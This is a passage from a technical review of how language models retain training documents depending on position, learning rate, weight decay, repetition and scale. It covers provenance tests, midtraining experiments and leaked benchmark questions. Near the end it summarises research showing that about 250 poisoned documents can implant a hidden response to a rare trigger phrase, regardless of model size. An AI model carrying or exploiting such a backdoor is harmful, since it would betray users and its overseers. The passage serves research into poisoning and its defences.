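Such small correlations become detectable with enough sequences. With n sequences, the correlation lies about ρ√n standard errors from zero. A correlation of 0.01 is invisible in 10,000 sequences, where it amounts to one standard error, but unmistakable in a million, where it amounts to ten. The test even turned up a labelling mistake. A widely used Pythia model that was supposed to have trained on the deduplicated Pile matched the order of the original Pile instead, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰. (The p-value is the probability of a correlation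 at least this large if the model had nothing to do with that training order.)

Kuditipudi and colleagues showed that the correlation in Pythia does not come entirely from the last few thousand updates, as it would if the model had forgotten everything earlier. They took 40,000 sequences from the first 70,000 updates and tested a checkpoint from update 140,000, at least 70,000 updates after each sequence first appeared. The p-value was 2 × 10⁻⁶⁶, which implies a correlation of about 0.09. Some of the sequences had appeared again in a second pass through the data, but that pass used a new random order, so it could not have produced a correlation with the original order.

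The line that Chang and colleagues fitted implies that a model retains nothing of a document after about 105 billion more tokens of training. The Pythia models trained on another 147 billion tokens after seeing even the latest sequences in the test. If their forgetting had followed that line, no trace of the sequences' order would have remained. A small trace did remain, so at least in these models, retention must level off or fall more slowly than the line.

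Potts, who also co-wrote the provenance study, shows the same thing with a graph of average loss. The graph tracks a model's loss on training batches from five points in its run. At update 80,000, the loss is lowest on the batch from update 75,000, followed by those from 50,000, 25,000 and 5,000. It is highest on the batch from update 100,000, which the model has not seen yet. When Potts runs the same comparison on a model that saw the data in a different order, the five batches can't be told apart by their loss.

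Later training weakens these traces but seldom removes them. The p-value was at most 10⁻⁸ in all but six of 41 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models. The three clearest failures were small Pythia models that fine-tuning had damaged, raising their loss on pretraining text from about 3 to between 4.5 and 5.6. For the Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights, the correlation implied by the p-values was about 0.08 before fine-tuning, 0.07 in a version trained with reinforcement learning, and 0.03 in one trained on a large set of instructions. After training on another 544 billion tokens, an OLMo model still showed the order of its first pass through the data.

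Recent batches also slightly influence what a model writes. When the researchers sampled text from the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model at update 100,000, eight-token phrases in that text matched later training batches more often than earlier ones. The researchers needed millions of tokens of output to detect this reliably.

### Midtraining with and without known documents

A rank correlation shows that later documents are retained better on average, but not by how much. Banaei and colleagues measured the amount directly in their OLMo 2 midtraining experiment. In all, they used 7,814 pairs of documents, matched by source, length and how well the model could already predict them. The inserted documents, one from each pair, made up 0.135% of the training tokens. The researchers scored both documents of each pair with 24 checkpoints from the new run and the matching checkpoints from the official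 one:

effect = (log probability in the new run − log probability in the official run) for the inserted document − the same difference for its partner

For each of 4,832 pairs of previously unseen documents, the researchers inserted one document once and held out the other. At the end of midtraining, the average effect was 0.0221 nats per token, which means each token of the inserted document became about 2% more probable. The effect favoured the inserted document in 85.4% of pairs, but it varied so much that it rarely identified a single document. A threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the held-out documents correctly flagged only 3.8% of the inserted ones. However, 13 pairs would usually be enough to show that the model had trained on a collection.

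Over the first 90% of the run, placing a document 1,000 updates later raised its effect on the finished model by 0.00036 nats per token. Banaei and colleagues describe this trend as flat to slightly increasing. At that rate, the effect of a document seen nine tenths of the way through the run would be about 0.007 nats per token larger than that of one seen a tenth of the way through, a difference of nearly a third of the average effect.

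Someone with only the final model might conclude that a document seen once is barely forgotten at all. The earlier checkpoints show otherwise:

| When the model saw the document | Highest measured effect (nats per token) | Share left at the end | Effect at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before update 4,000 | 0.0843 | 21% | 0.018 |
| After update 20,000 | 0.0217 | 82% | 0.018 |

The early documents had initial gains about four times as large as those of the late documents, but lost most of them, while the late documents lost little. The two groups finished level because the learning rate fell linearly from 7.4 × 10⁻⁵ to zero, so later documents had smaller initial gains but also less training after them. Both groups ended below the run's average of 0.0221, so some documents in between must have ended higher than both.

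The 21% is an upper limit, because the first checkpoint after each insertion missed part of the initial gain. The data mixture could also have contributed to the differences, since Banaei and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of a document's position among the other data from the effect of the learning rate at that point.

### More copies, related papers and post-training

For scientific papers, the final effect grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of copies:

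| Copies | Effect at the end (nats per token) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0232 |
| 2 | 0.0396 |
| 4 | 0.0802 |
| 8 | 0.1593 |
| 16 | 0.3281 |
| 32 | 0.7258 |

With 32 copies, the average token became about twice as probable. Individual papers also became easier to identify as the number of copies rose. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the researchers detected 6% of papers inserted once, 41% inserted four times and 79% inserted eight times. These detection rates are rough because each level above one copy had only about 100 pairs, except the highest, which had 40.

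The study also includes a small test of the packing problem in Hubble. For 60 papers, the researchers put all four copies within a stretch of 1% of the run, or about 240 updates. The final effect was 0.0757, compared with 0.0802 for four copies that were not confined. With so few papers, the difference could easily be chance. Packing four copies together therefore seems to matter little, which makes packing a less likely explanation for the advantage of Hubble's last quarter, although it could still matter with 256 copies.

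Part of what the model retained was tied to the exact form of the text. In one experiment, researchers inserted papers as LaTeX source, the code that authors write, and then tested text extracted from the PDFs of the same papers. The effect on the PDF text was about 35% of the effect on the source, with a wide uncertainty range of 10% to 53%. The model also gained from one more exposure to Wikipedia pages from its earlier training, with an effect of 0.0164, close to the 0.018 for new pages.

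A separate set of papers that the model never saw gained 0.044 nats per token, about as much as the held-out papers. Unseen Wikipedia pages gained only 0.011 and forum posts 0.007. The papers probably gained more because scientific papers made up 90% of the inserted tokens, although differences in how the two runs used their hardware may also have contributed.

Without a matching held-out document to compare against, a researcher could easily mistake this shared gain for memory of a particular document. Banaei and colleagues compared groups of 13 papers with forum posts, none of which the model had seen, and the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time.

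Finally, the researchers put both models through the official post-training recipe. After supervised fine-tuning, 70% of the average effect remained. This rose to 90% after preference optimisation and was 89% after reinforcement learning. A model can't recover forgotten papers from preference data, so some of these changes must come from post-training making the model's probabilities more or less extreme in general. The spread between pairs shrank and grew with the average. Relative to that spread, the effect fell at every stage and ended at 77% of its original size.

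The average also doesn't show how much the effects for individual pairs changed. The correlation between a pair's effect before and after post-training was only 0.32, so many of the documents with the strongest traces afterward were not the ones that had the strongest traces before.

### Reconciling the results

The studies disagree less than their headlines suggest, because they applied different tests to documents with very different numbers of copies.

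| Study | Copies of each text | Test | Are late documents retained better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biderman and colleagues | However many the Pile contained | Exact completion of 32 tokens | No difference found |
| Wei and colleagues | Up to 256 | Loss, choice between answers, and completion | Yes, by a wide margin |
| Kuditipudi and colleagues | However many the training data contained | Rank correlation over many sequences | Yes, by a tiny margin |
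| Banaei and colleagues | Mostly 1, up to 32 | Comparison with a twin run and a held-out partner | Slightly, until near the end of the run |

The effect of a single exposure is too small for an exact-completion test to detect. An extra 0.0221 nats per token over 32 tokens adds up to about 0.7 nats, which roughly doubles the probability of the whole continuation. If the model had a one-in-a-billion chance of producing it before, it now has a two-in-a-billion chance. Sequences that a model can complete word for word have usually appeared many times in training or are easy to predict, so the timing of any one copy makes little difference. Pythia's even spread is therefore compatible with the faint order effects that Kuditipudi and colleagues found in the same models.

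Differences in sensitivity can also explain why Hubble seemed to forget its first-quarter texts while Pythia retained a trace of much older text. Wei and colleagues looked for visible memorisation in a limited set of texts. They could have missed a remaining effect of a hundredth of a nat per token, which would be enough to shift a correlation across tens of thousands of sequences.

The remaining contrast is between Hubble, where late placement helped greatly, and the OLMo 2 experiment, where it hardly mattered. Both used models with about 1 billion weights and batches of 2.1 million tokens, so their learning rate schedules are easy to compare. Adding up the learning rates of all the updates after a document gives a rough idea of how much later training could have overwritten it. The total is about 6.3 for a text at the end of Hubble's first quarter, about seven times the 0.9 for a document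 at the very start of OLMo 2's midtraining.

Late texts also had more effect in Hubble. Its learning rate never fell below a tenth of the peak, so even the last insertions changed the weights appreciably. In OLMo 2's midtraining, the learning rate fell to zero and the final documents had little effect. A developer who wants a model to retain a document should therefore avoid placing it in the last few updates if the learning rate is going to zero.

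## Why does a document's position in training change how much is retained?

The learning rate sets how far a document's own update moves the weights and how far every later update moves them again. Weight decay shrinks all the weights slightly at each update, and so shrinks the document's contribution to them. For AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models, a short formula combines these effects and gives each update's share in the final weights. It predicts the outcomes of several experiments, but it leaves out interference between documents, which probably causes most of the forgetting.

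### The final weights as an average of past updates

At each update, AdamW shrinks the old weights a little and adds a new step:

new weights = (1 − ηλ) × old weights − η × step

Here η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay, which developers typically set to 0.1. The step is a running average of recent gradients, rescaled so that its size depends little on how large the gradients are.

Suppose ηλ were 0.1, which is far too large for real training but easy to follow. After the first update, the starting weights count for 90% of the result and the first step for 10%. The second update shrinks these to 81% and 9% and adds its own 10%. After the third, the starting weights are at 72.9% and the three steps at 8.1%, 9% and 10%. The shares always add up to 100%, so the current weights are a weighted average of the starting point and all the steps so far. (The quantity being averaged is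 −step/λ, because η × step equals ηλ × step/λ.)

Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset size*, first described AdamW this way. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Straight to Zero*, then derived the shares for a learning rate that changes during training. In a run of T updates,

share of update i = ηᵢλ × (1 − ηᵢ₊₁λ) × (1 − ηᵢ₊₂λ) × … × (1 − η_Tλ)

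An update's final share of the weights is its share when it happens, multiplied by the fraction that each later update leaves. If the learning rate is constant, the latest update always has the largest share. If the learning rate falls, later updates start with a smaller share but lose less of it. Shares then keep rising from one update to the next only while the learning rate falls by a smaller percentage per update than weight decay takes off the weights.

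The formula is exact for a given sequence of steps. But each step depends on the current weights, so removing one document would also change every later step. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues acknowledge this and use the average as a conceptual model, which they justify by how well it predicts experimental results.

### A worked case

Take a run in which the learning rate falls in a straight line from its peak to zero, with no warm-up, and in which peak learning rate × weight decay × number of updates = 10. When a fraction r of the run remains, the learning rate is r times its peak. The sum of ηλ over the rest of the run is then the area of a triangle, ½ × r × 10r = 5r². Because each ηλ is tiny, multiplying all the factors (1 − ηλ) gives almost exactly e^(−5r²), so

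combined share of the last fraction r of the run ≈ 1 − e^(−5r²)

The last tenth's share is 1 − e^(−0.05), or 4.9%. The seventh tenth begins with r = 0.4 and ends with r = 0.3, so its share is e^(−0.45) − e^(−0.8), or 19%. The table also gives the shares for two other schedules with the same peak, weight decay and number of updates.

| Tenth of training | Constant rate | Linear fall to zero | Cut to 1% of peak after 70% |
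|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | under 0.1% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| 2nd | under 0.1% | 2.3% | 0.4% |
| 3rd | 0.1% | 4.6% | 1.1% |
| 4th | 0.2% | 7.9% | 3.1% |
| 5th | 0.4% | 12.1% | 8.3% |
| 6th | 1.2% | 16.3% | 22.6% |
| 7th | 3.1% | 18.8% | 61.3% |
| 8th | 8.6% | 18.1% | 1.0% |
| 9th | 23.3% | 13.2% | 1.0% |
| 10th | 63.2% | 4.9% | 1.0% |

Under the linear schedule, the update with the largest share comes 68% of the way through training, and the random starting weights still account for 0.7%. Under the constant rate, the last two tenths of training together account for 86%, and a document from the first half has almost no share.

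### Scoring a finished model on its own training data

A model may not remember a text even if that text has a large share in the weights. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2026) tested this in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* by measuring finished models' loss on their own training batches, in the original order. They call the result a training re-evaluation curve. The batches all came from the same shuffled mixture, so they were equally hard on average, and a model that retained them equally would produce a flat curve.

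The models had about the same loss on early batches as on text they had never seen. Their loss was a few hundredths of a nat per token lower on later batches, but in runs where the learning rate fell to zero, it rose again on batches seen just before the end of training.

The team computed nearly 600 of these curves, for models with 111 million to 3.9 billion weights. In one set of runs with a 610-million-weight model, they varied the learning rate, the weight decay and the batch size one at a time, each over a sixteenfold range. The shape of the curve depended almost entirely on a single number:

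τ = 1 / (peak learning rate × weight decay × number of updates)

Doubling the learning rate, doubling the weight decay and halving the batch size (which doubles the number of updates) all had the same effect on the curve's shape. The averaging formula predicts this because all three changes double the same product. A larger τ, which spreads the average over more of the run, moved the dip earlier. Models with 111 million to 3.3 billion weights had similar curves when their values of τ were similar and the amount of data per weight was the same. Turning off momentum left the shape almost unchanged.

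### Ten positions for the same data

The re-evaluation curve would be more useful if it also showed where to put valuable data. Bergsma and colleagues tested whether it does by training 610-million-weight models on 50 billion tokens each. Five billion of those tokens came from a mixture rich in computer code, and the other 45 billion contained no data from the code-hosting site GitHub. For each of three learning rate schedules, they trained ten models, each with the code mixture in a different tenth of the run. They then tested all 30 models on held-out text from that mixture. With their settings, the product in the worked case is 9.8, so the table above applies closely, except that their learning rate warmed up over the first tenth of the run.

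In one schedule, the learning rate dropped to a hundredth of its peak after 70% of training, and the best position for a document was just before the drop. This matches the table, where the seventh tenth of training has 61% of the weight and each later tenth has 1%. It also fits Jagielski and colleagues' finding that models forgot images inserted just before a sudden drop in learning rate more slowly than those inserted just after. A developer watching the ordinary training loss would have chosen a different position, because that loss falls fastest after the drop.

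Under the other two schedules too, the model did best on held-out code when the code was in the tenth of the run with the lowest re-evaluation loss. Placing the code in any tenth beat leaving it out, but only the best placement beat mixing it evenly through the run. That placement also gave the worst loss on general text, because the code displaced general text where that text would have helped most.

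These models were trained on billions of tokens and tested on new code, so the experiment shows where in training a body of data improves a skill. It doesn't directly show that a model retains a single document best at the same point, although the re-evaluation curve does measure loss on text the model trained on. The curve is also a poor guide for choosing between learning rate schedules. For example, placing code in the last tenth of a run whose learning rate fell only to 10% of its peak gave better results than placing it at many positions in a run whose rate fell to zero, even where the second run had the lower re-evaluation loss.

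Bergsma and colleagues also offer an explanation for a result from Meta's Llama 3 models. Training on practice problems for a maths benchmark at the very end of pretraining greatly improved the model with 8 billion weights but not the one with 405 billion. The larger model's final phase lasted only 40 million tokens, or about three updates, while the learning rate fell from 8 × 10⁻⁷ to zero. So few updates, each so small, could hardly have changed the weights. The larger model may also have had less to gain from the problems.

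### The discount on early updates

In the worked case, the last tenth of a linear run has only 4.9% of the weight, about a quarter of the seventh tenth's share. Yet when Bergsma and colleagues lowered the learning rate linearly to zero, the last tenth was still the best place for the code. Averaging alone gets this wrong, so they added a discount for age:

depth of the dip at position t ∝ √(share of the update) × tᵐ

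The position t runs from 0 at the start of training to 1 at the end. The power m grows with the amount of data per weight and with the product in the worked case. For the settings of the placement test, the fitted rule gives an m of about 8. The discount leaves an update 90% of the way through training with 43% of its effect, one at 70% with 6%, and one at 50% with 0.4%. It moves the predicted low point of the curve from 68% of the way through the run to about 94%, which agrees with the experiment in falling within the last tenth of the run but before the end.

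The team fitted the rule for m to models with 111 million weights. For models up to 3.3 billion weights, the correlation between predicted and measured curves was still about 0.98.

A comparison between two models with 3.9 billion weights isolates the discount. Both trained on the same data with the same learning rates, weight decay and batch size, so the averaging formula gives the same shares for both. One started from random weights and the other from a model already trained on 900 billion tokens. The pretrained model's curve closely followed the shares, while the curve of the model that started from scratch dipped only near the very end.

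Bergsma and colleagues explain the discount with a simplified model of the loss. A training step moves the weights in a direction that improves the prediction of one batch, given all the other weights at that moment. As training changes those other weights, the best direction for the same batch changes too. The old step is still part of the average, but it may no longer help predict the text it came from and can even make the prediction worse. Weights change most early in a run, so early steps go out of date fastest. A pretrained model has already made most of these changes, which is why the discount hardly affected the second model.

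### Forgetting without weight decay

If weight decay is zero, the averaging formula predicts no fading, because each (1 − ηλ) factor equals 1 and every past step stays in the weights at full size. However, *Octen-WebGR* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports forgetting in models trained without weight decay.

One study used generative retrieval, in which a language model replaces a search index. Given a query such as "nyt connections", the model outputs a two-token code that stands for one web page. The larger of the study's two released models has 4 billion weights and covers 201 million pages. It was trained on more than a billion query–page pairs, most of which appeared only a few times in training. The pairs came in random order, so those seen early were no harder on average than those seen late.

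Xu and colleagues compared how well the model retained each pair with the sum of the learning rates over all updates since it last saw that pair. In the first round of training on the full set of pages, the right page stayed among the model's top ten answers until this sum reached about 0.29. The model had forgotten half of the pairs by the time the sum reached about 0.42, and nearly all of them once it passed 0.56. At the peak learning rate of 10⁻⁴, a sum of 0.42 corresponds to 4,200 updates.

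The number of updates alone predicted forgetting much less well than the summed learning rate did. In a later round, the model went through about 5,900 updates after seeing one group of pairs, which would have been enough to erase them at the peak learning rate. But the learning rate was falling by then, so the sum came to only about 0.30, and the model ranked the right page first for 88% of these pairs, as often as for pairs it had seen later. With batches half to four times the original size and the learning rate scaled to match, the model lost the same share of what it had learned over the same summed learning rate.

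Chang and colleagues' model forgot more slowly at later checkpoints, where the learning rate was lower. It may have been forgetting just as fast relative to the learning rate summed over training steps.

Xu and colleagues attribute the loss to interference. The old step remains in the weights, but later steps for other pairs change the same weights and alter the model's output. Their results come from single runs, and the task is harsher than ordinary pretraining. A page's code is arbitrary, so general knowledge of language doesn't help a model predict it, and a top-ten test makes gradual weakening look like a sudden loss. A smaller experiment measured probability instead and found that what the models had learned about the first half of the code faded gradually. The thresholds therefore don't carry over to documents in pretraining, although the link to summed learning rate might.

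The same project separated the effect of the learning rate at exposure from the effect of later training. The researchers trained two versions of the model on the same pairs in the same order, but with different learning rate schedules. They compared pairs for which the learning rates summed over all later training were almost the same, 0.45 in one version and 0.44 in the other. In the version that saw these pairs at 79% of the peak rate, the right page came first 6.2 percentage points more often than before that round. The gain was only 0.3 points in the version that saw them at 35% of the peak. The model learned almost nothing from pairs shown at a fifth of the peak rate or less. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend showing important pairs late, but while the learning rate is still at least a quarter of its peak.

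Their direct evidence for late placement is mixed. In the third round, the model ranked the right page first for 45% of the pairs it saw during the final fall in the learning rate and 30% of those it saw earlier. When the researchers sampled pairs by how often people clicked on them, the gap shrank to 1.8 points, which could be due to chance. The fourth round showed no gap, but there the learning rate fell over three quarters of the round, so most pairs counted as late.

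### Decay or interference?

The two explanations are hard to tell apart by timing, because both depend on the summed learning rate. Multiplying the factors (1 − ηλ) over all later updates gives approximately

fraction of a step left after weight decay ≈ e^(−λ × summed learning rate)

Weight decay shrinks earlier updates too slowly to explain the forgetting seen in two studies. Chang and colleagues' model kept only about a third of its initial gain from a document after 1,000 updates. Its learning rate was at most 2.8 × 10⁻⁴, so the learning rates over those updates summed to at most 0.28, and a typical weight decay of 0.1 would have removed less than 3% of the original step. In Hubble, the learning rates after the first quarter of training summed to about 6.3. The same weight decay would leave about half of each earlier step, yet the model no longer showed any memorisation of texts it had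 seen up to 256 times.

Weight decay still matters, because Bergsma and colleagues changed the shape of their curves by varying it alone. Part of its effect could come through interference from later updates. Weight decay keeps the weights small, so a later step of the same size changes them by a larger proportion and may disrupt more of what they encode. If so, τ could predict the re-evaluation curve well even if shrinkage causes little of the forgetting. Neither study tests this directly.

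### When to add new data and when to lower the learning rate

A model retains a document best when the learning rate is high as the model sees it and low afterwards. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) describes more than 250 runs that varied the data schedule and the learning rate schedule. The main model had 630 million weights and trained on 200 billion tokens of web text, then on another 21 billion tokens that included a fixed amount of mathematical text. The researchers either saved all the maths for a final stage of its own or started it earlier, mixed with web text.

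The best time to introduce the maths depended on the learning rate. Saving all of it for the end gave the lowest loss on maths when the rate stayed constant, but starting earlier and mixing it with web text was better when the rate fell throughout the extra training. The pattern was the same for all three amounts of maths tested, and in a larger model of a different design.

The paper explains this with a simplified mathematical model in which some features matter only for maths. Web text doesn't train these features, but its random noise still disturbs them. The final loss depends on the summed learning rate of all the maths updates and on how much maths training follows each disturbance to correct it. With a constant learning rate, the sum is the same wherever the maths is placed, so the end is best because it leaves the most maths training to correct earlier noise. With a falling rate,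 earlier maths gets larger steps, which increases the sum. For a long run with a falling rate, and under further assumptions about the data, the best plan starts with web text alone, then mixes in a growing share of maths, and ends with maths alone.

The researchers also kept the data fixed and varied when the learning rate began to fall. In all 19 sets of runs, the loss was lowest when the rate stayed high as the maths began and fell only over the last 10% to 40% of the maths period. Keeping the rate constant, or lowering it from the start of the maths, gave a higher loss. Like the ten-position test, these runs measure performance on new text rather than memory of particular documents.

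### When midtraining raises the learning rate again

In Olmo 3, the learning rate jumped about sevenfold at the start of midtraining before falling to zero. Under both explanations, a model should retain more from the first update of midtraining than from the last update of pretraining, because the learning rate is higher at the first and almost the same amount of training follows either one. The end of pretraining is therefore a poor place for a document that the model should retain, even though it comes late in the run.

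The two explanations predict very different answers for how much midtraining erased of what the model learned in pretraining. Midtraining lasted about 48,000 updates, with a summed learning rate of about 5.0. At a weight decay of 0.1, averaging predicts that midtraining shrinks every pretraining step's contribution to 61% of its earlier size, regardless of when the step happened. Interference could erase much more. The restart made midtraining more disruptive than its length suggests, because its 100 billion tokens had a larger summed learning rate than the last 590 billion or so tokens of pretraining (the final tenth), whose sum was about 4.6.

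They also disagree about the best position within midtraining. Under averaging, shares are largest at the start of the stage, and the first tenth has about 12 times the weight of the last. The age discount would move the best position somewhat later, and it would be later still if documents fade faster than weight decay implies. For example, if a document lost half its effect for every 0.42 of summed learning rate, roughly the halfway mark in Octen-WebGR, the best position would be about three quarters of the way through.

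For Banaei and colleagues' midtraining experiment on OLMo 2, averaging with a weight decay of 0.1 predicts that a document seen a tenth of the way through would end with about eight times the weight of one seen nine tenths of the way through. In the experiment, the model gained more from early documents at first but also forgot more of them. These effects roughly cancelled, and the later documents ended slightly ahead. Weight decay was far too weak to cause that much forgetting over such a short stage, so later updates must have caused most of it.

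Bergsma and colleagues restarted training on their model that had seen 900 billion tokens and whose learning rate had already reached zero. They raised the rate again for another 18 billion tokens and inserted 1.3 billion tokens of a maths-rich mixture, either a little past the middle of this stage or at its end. The middle was better at all three restart rates they tried, though the differences were small. They did not try the beginning, so the experiment doesn't show whether the beginning or the middle is better.

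Restarting also harms the model as a whole. At the highest of the three restart rates, the model ended with a higher loss on maths than before the extra training, even with the maths in the better position. In Xu and colleagues' project, accuracy dropped by 4.6 percentage points at the start of the second round and 3.6 at the start of the third before it recovered, and they advise against raising the rate again. Bergsma and colleagues avoided the restart by inserting the same maths mixture about 97% of the way through the original pretraining run, and the model did as well as the best restarted model.

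## How do repetition, corpus size and model size change what is retained?

Each time a document appears in training, the model's gain from it adds to whatever it still retains from earlier appearances. The total builds up more when the gap between appearances is short compared with the time the model takes to forget. Adding other text to the corpus widens the gap, and a larger model seems to forget more slowly, so increasing both together can leave the total roughly unchanged.

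### How repeated gains add up

Suppose each exposure adds a gain g to the log probability of a text, and a fraction e^(−t/s) of that gain remains after t updates. The constant s is the forgetting time, after which 37% of the gain remains. If the text comes back every d updates, then just after an exposure the model has the full new gain, plus e^(−d/s) of the previous one, plus e^(−2d/s) of the one before that, and so on. Each term is e^(−d/s) times its neighbour, so the sum is a geometric series and settles at

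level just after an exposure = g / (1 − e^(−d/s))

If the forgetting time is 10,000 updates and each appearance of a text adds a gain of g, a text that returns every 1,000 updates eventually peaks at about 10.5g after each appearance and falls only to 9.5g before the next. A text that returns every 50,000 updates peaks at about 1.01g, because less than 1% of each gain survives until the next appearance.

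Averaged over the whole interval, the level is g × s / d. With N copies spread evenly over T updates, the interval is T / N, so

average level = g × s × N / T

In a run much longer than the forgetting time, doubling the corpus halves the retained level unless the number of copies also doubles. In a run much shorter than the forgetting time, hardly anything is forgotten, so the total is close to N × g and only the number of copies matters.

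The formula fits the OLMo 2 midtraining experiment, where the effect of extra copies was nearly proportional to their number. It also fits Hubble, where memorisation was weaker in the larger corpus. The text that Wei and colleagues inserted made up 0.016% of the tokens in that corpus, compared with 0.08% in the smaller one.

Exponential decay is a simplification, and the total depends on the shape of the curve. The line that Chang and colleagues fitted drops much faster at first, leaving 35% of a gain after 1,000 updates, compared with 90% in the example above. With that line, the remainders add up to about 3.4g instead of 10.5g. The formula also assumes that repetition changes neither g nor s, but Jagielski and colleagues found that models forget repeated examples more slowly.

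### Leaked test questions

When questions from a benchmark, a standard test for models, leak into the training data, a model's score may overstate its ability. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) tested how long this advantage lasts in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* They trained models with 124 million to 1.6 billion weights on educational web text and inserted questions from seven benchmarks at random positions. Each inserted question appeared 4, 12, 32 or 144 times (the paper gives both 32 and 36 for the third group). They measured the effect of the leak by comparing the models' accuracy on these questions with their accuracy on 10,000 held-out questions.

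The comparison would be invalid if learning one question helped the model answer another. All seven benchmarks contained near-duplicate questions, so the researchers filtered them out. As a check, they tested a heavily contaminated model and a clean one on held-out questions. The contaminated model scored 42.2% and the clean one 41.9%.

As expected, the advantage grew with more copies or a larger model and shrank with more training text, when the other two factors stayed fixed. On 7 billion tokens, four copies of a question gave the smallest model an advantage of 5 percentage points and the largest one 20. The researchers measured the amount of training text against the Chinchilla rule, a 2022 guideline that recommends about 20 training tokens per weight. Twelve copies gave the 124-million-weight model an advantage of 18 points at twice the recommended amount, but made no detectable difference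 at 15 times the recommended amount.

The result changes when the model and the corpus grow together. These are the advantages, in percentage points, for models trained on the Chinchilla amount of text:

| Weights | Tokens (approx.) | 4 copies | 12 copies | 32 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 2.5 billion | 6 | 15 | 38 | 54 |
| 350 million | 7 billion | 11 | 25 | 44 | 51 |
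| 774 million | 15.5 billion | 16 | 32 | 44 | 47 |
| 1.6 billion | 32 billion | 16 | 30 | 40 | 43 |

The corpus grows about thirteenfold from the first row to the last, yet the effect of four copies more than doubles. The fall in the last column is weak evidence about memory. All four models answered 95% or 96% of that column's questions correctly, but the larger models did better on the held-out questions, which left less room for an advantage over them.

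To see how the advantage fades, Bordt and colleagues trained the smallest model on one Chinchilla amount of clean text (about 2.5 billion tokens), inserted all the questions during the second, and then returned to clean text. After one more Chinchilla amount, every group of questions still had an advantage. After five, none did, not even the questions with 144 copies. "Completely forgotten" here means that accuracy no longer differed. A difference of a few thousandths of a nat in log-probability could have remained, like the faint traces of training order in Pythia.

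Models are less likely to forget text when copies of it keep appearing during training. In a run that combined ten experiments, Bordt and Pawelczyk spread leaked questions across seven times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data. At the end of training, questions with 144 copies still had a 19-point advantage over unleaked questions, compared with about one point for questions with four copies.

### Even spacing and slow forgetting in larger models

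Bordt and colleagues found that questions were retained best when their copies happened to be spread most evenly through the run, less well when most copies fell late, and worst when most fell early. If every copy added the same gain, the questions with mostly late copies should have been retained best. A falling learning rate could explain the difference, since late copies would then add less. Extra copies in quick succession may also add less because the model already predicts the text well.

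There is little other evidence on spacing. In fine-tuning experiments by Schwarzschild and colleagues, canaries that appeared twice ended with higher exposure when the appearances were 125 updates apart than when they were 16 apart, even though the last appearance came at about the same point. But the learning rate was falling, so the wider gap also meant that the first appearance came when the rate was higher.

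Bordt and colleagues repeated the leak in two OLMo models partway through pretraining, using four copies of each question from four benchmarks. The accuracy of the model with 7 billion weights rose by 17 points on average, and 87% of that rise was gone 25,000 updates later. If the decay was roughly exponential, the forgetting time was about 12,000 updates, close to the value in the worked example. The model with 1 billion weights forgot much sooner. Its curve lined up well with the larger model's when the researchers stretched it by a factor of 5.9, the ratio of the two models' sizes.

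Two models are weak evidence for a rule, but suppose the forgetting time does grow in proportion to model size. Training length also grows in proportion to model size under the Chinchilla rule, so s / T in the formula for the average level would stay constant, and the level would depend only on the number of copies and the gain from each. This would explain why the table shows no dilution. Many current models depart widely from the Chinchilla rule, however. The 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 model trained on about 850 tokens per weight in pretraining, 42 times the recommended amount, so a fixed number of copies should have much less effect on it.

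### Changing the weight decay

The averaging formula for AdamW gives the fraction of an old update that weight decay leaves in the weights. To test whether this fraction predicts forgetting, Bordt and colleagues continued training the small model from just after the leak with four values of weight decay, changing nothing else. Stronger decay made the model forget faster. They needed 62,500 updates to observe the forgetting at a weight decay of 0.1, but only 120 at the strongest setting.

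In all four cases, the advantage of the questions with 144 copies disappeared faster than the fraction given by the formula. The model also forgot when weight decay was zero. Interference from other text must therefore add to the effect of weight decay.

Bordt and colleagues then used the fraction as a rough upper limit on retention in training runs too large to repeat. For OLMo 7B, the contributions from the first 40% of training had shrunk to almost nothing by the end. For Llama 3 405B, the same was true of the first 10%, assuming a weight decay of 0.1. They infer that these models have probably forgotten the data from those periods. The limit is a hypothesis, because early data can still have shaped the course of later training.

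### When a near-constant number of documents is enough

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that teaching a model a hidden response to a rare trigger phrase was no harder in a larger corpus, even though the documents that taught it were more diluted. About 250 of these documents had similar effects on models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, trained on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. With 100 documents, the response did not take hold in models of any size.

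Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the dilution. Slower forgetting in larger models would also offset it, and their main comparison can't separate the two because it followed the Chinchilla rule, so corpus size grew with model size, as in the table of leaked questions. They also varied corpus size alone, but only for their two smaller model sizes and between half and twice the Chinchilla amount. The leaked questions lost their effect at much higher ratios of tokens to weights, and it is unknown whether 250 documents would be enough at 850 tokens per weight.

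The count is also less remarkable than its small share of the corpus suggests, because all 250 documents taught the same response. That is a lot of exposures compared with the leaked questions, which the models had to learn separately and for which 144 exposures were enough to give near-perfect accuracy at every model size.

Perhaps the planted response survived because nothing in the corpus contradicted it. A rare trigger phrase hardly occurs in ordinary text, so no other document trains the model to respond to it normally. When a corpus contains both true and false versions of a fact, their proportions matter. In *Layer of Truth* (2025), researchers continued pretraining on mixtures of correct and false statements, and models of every size gave more false answers as the false share rose. Even when at least 90% of the statements were false, the share of false answers peaked at about 64%.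 *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) reports a test with equal numbers of correct and randomly corrupted answers to the same problems. A model with 86 million weights preferred the correct answer 59% of the time, and smaller ones did no better than chance.

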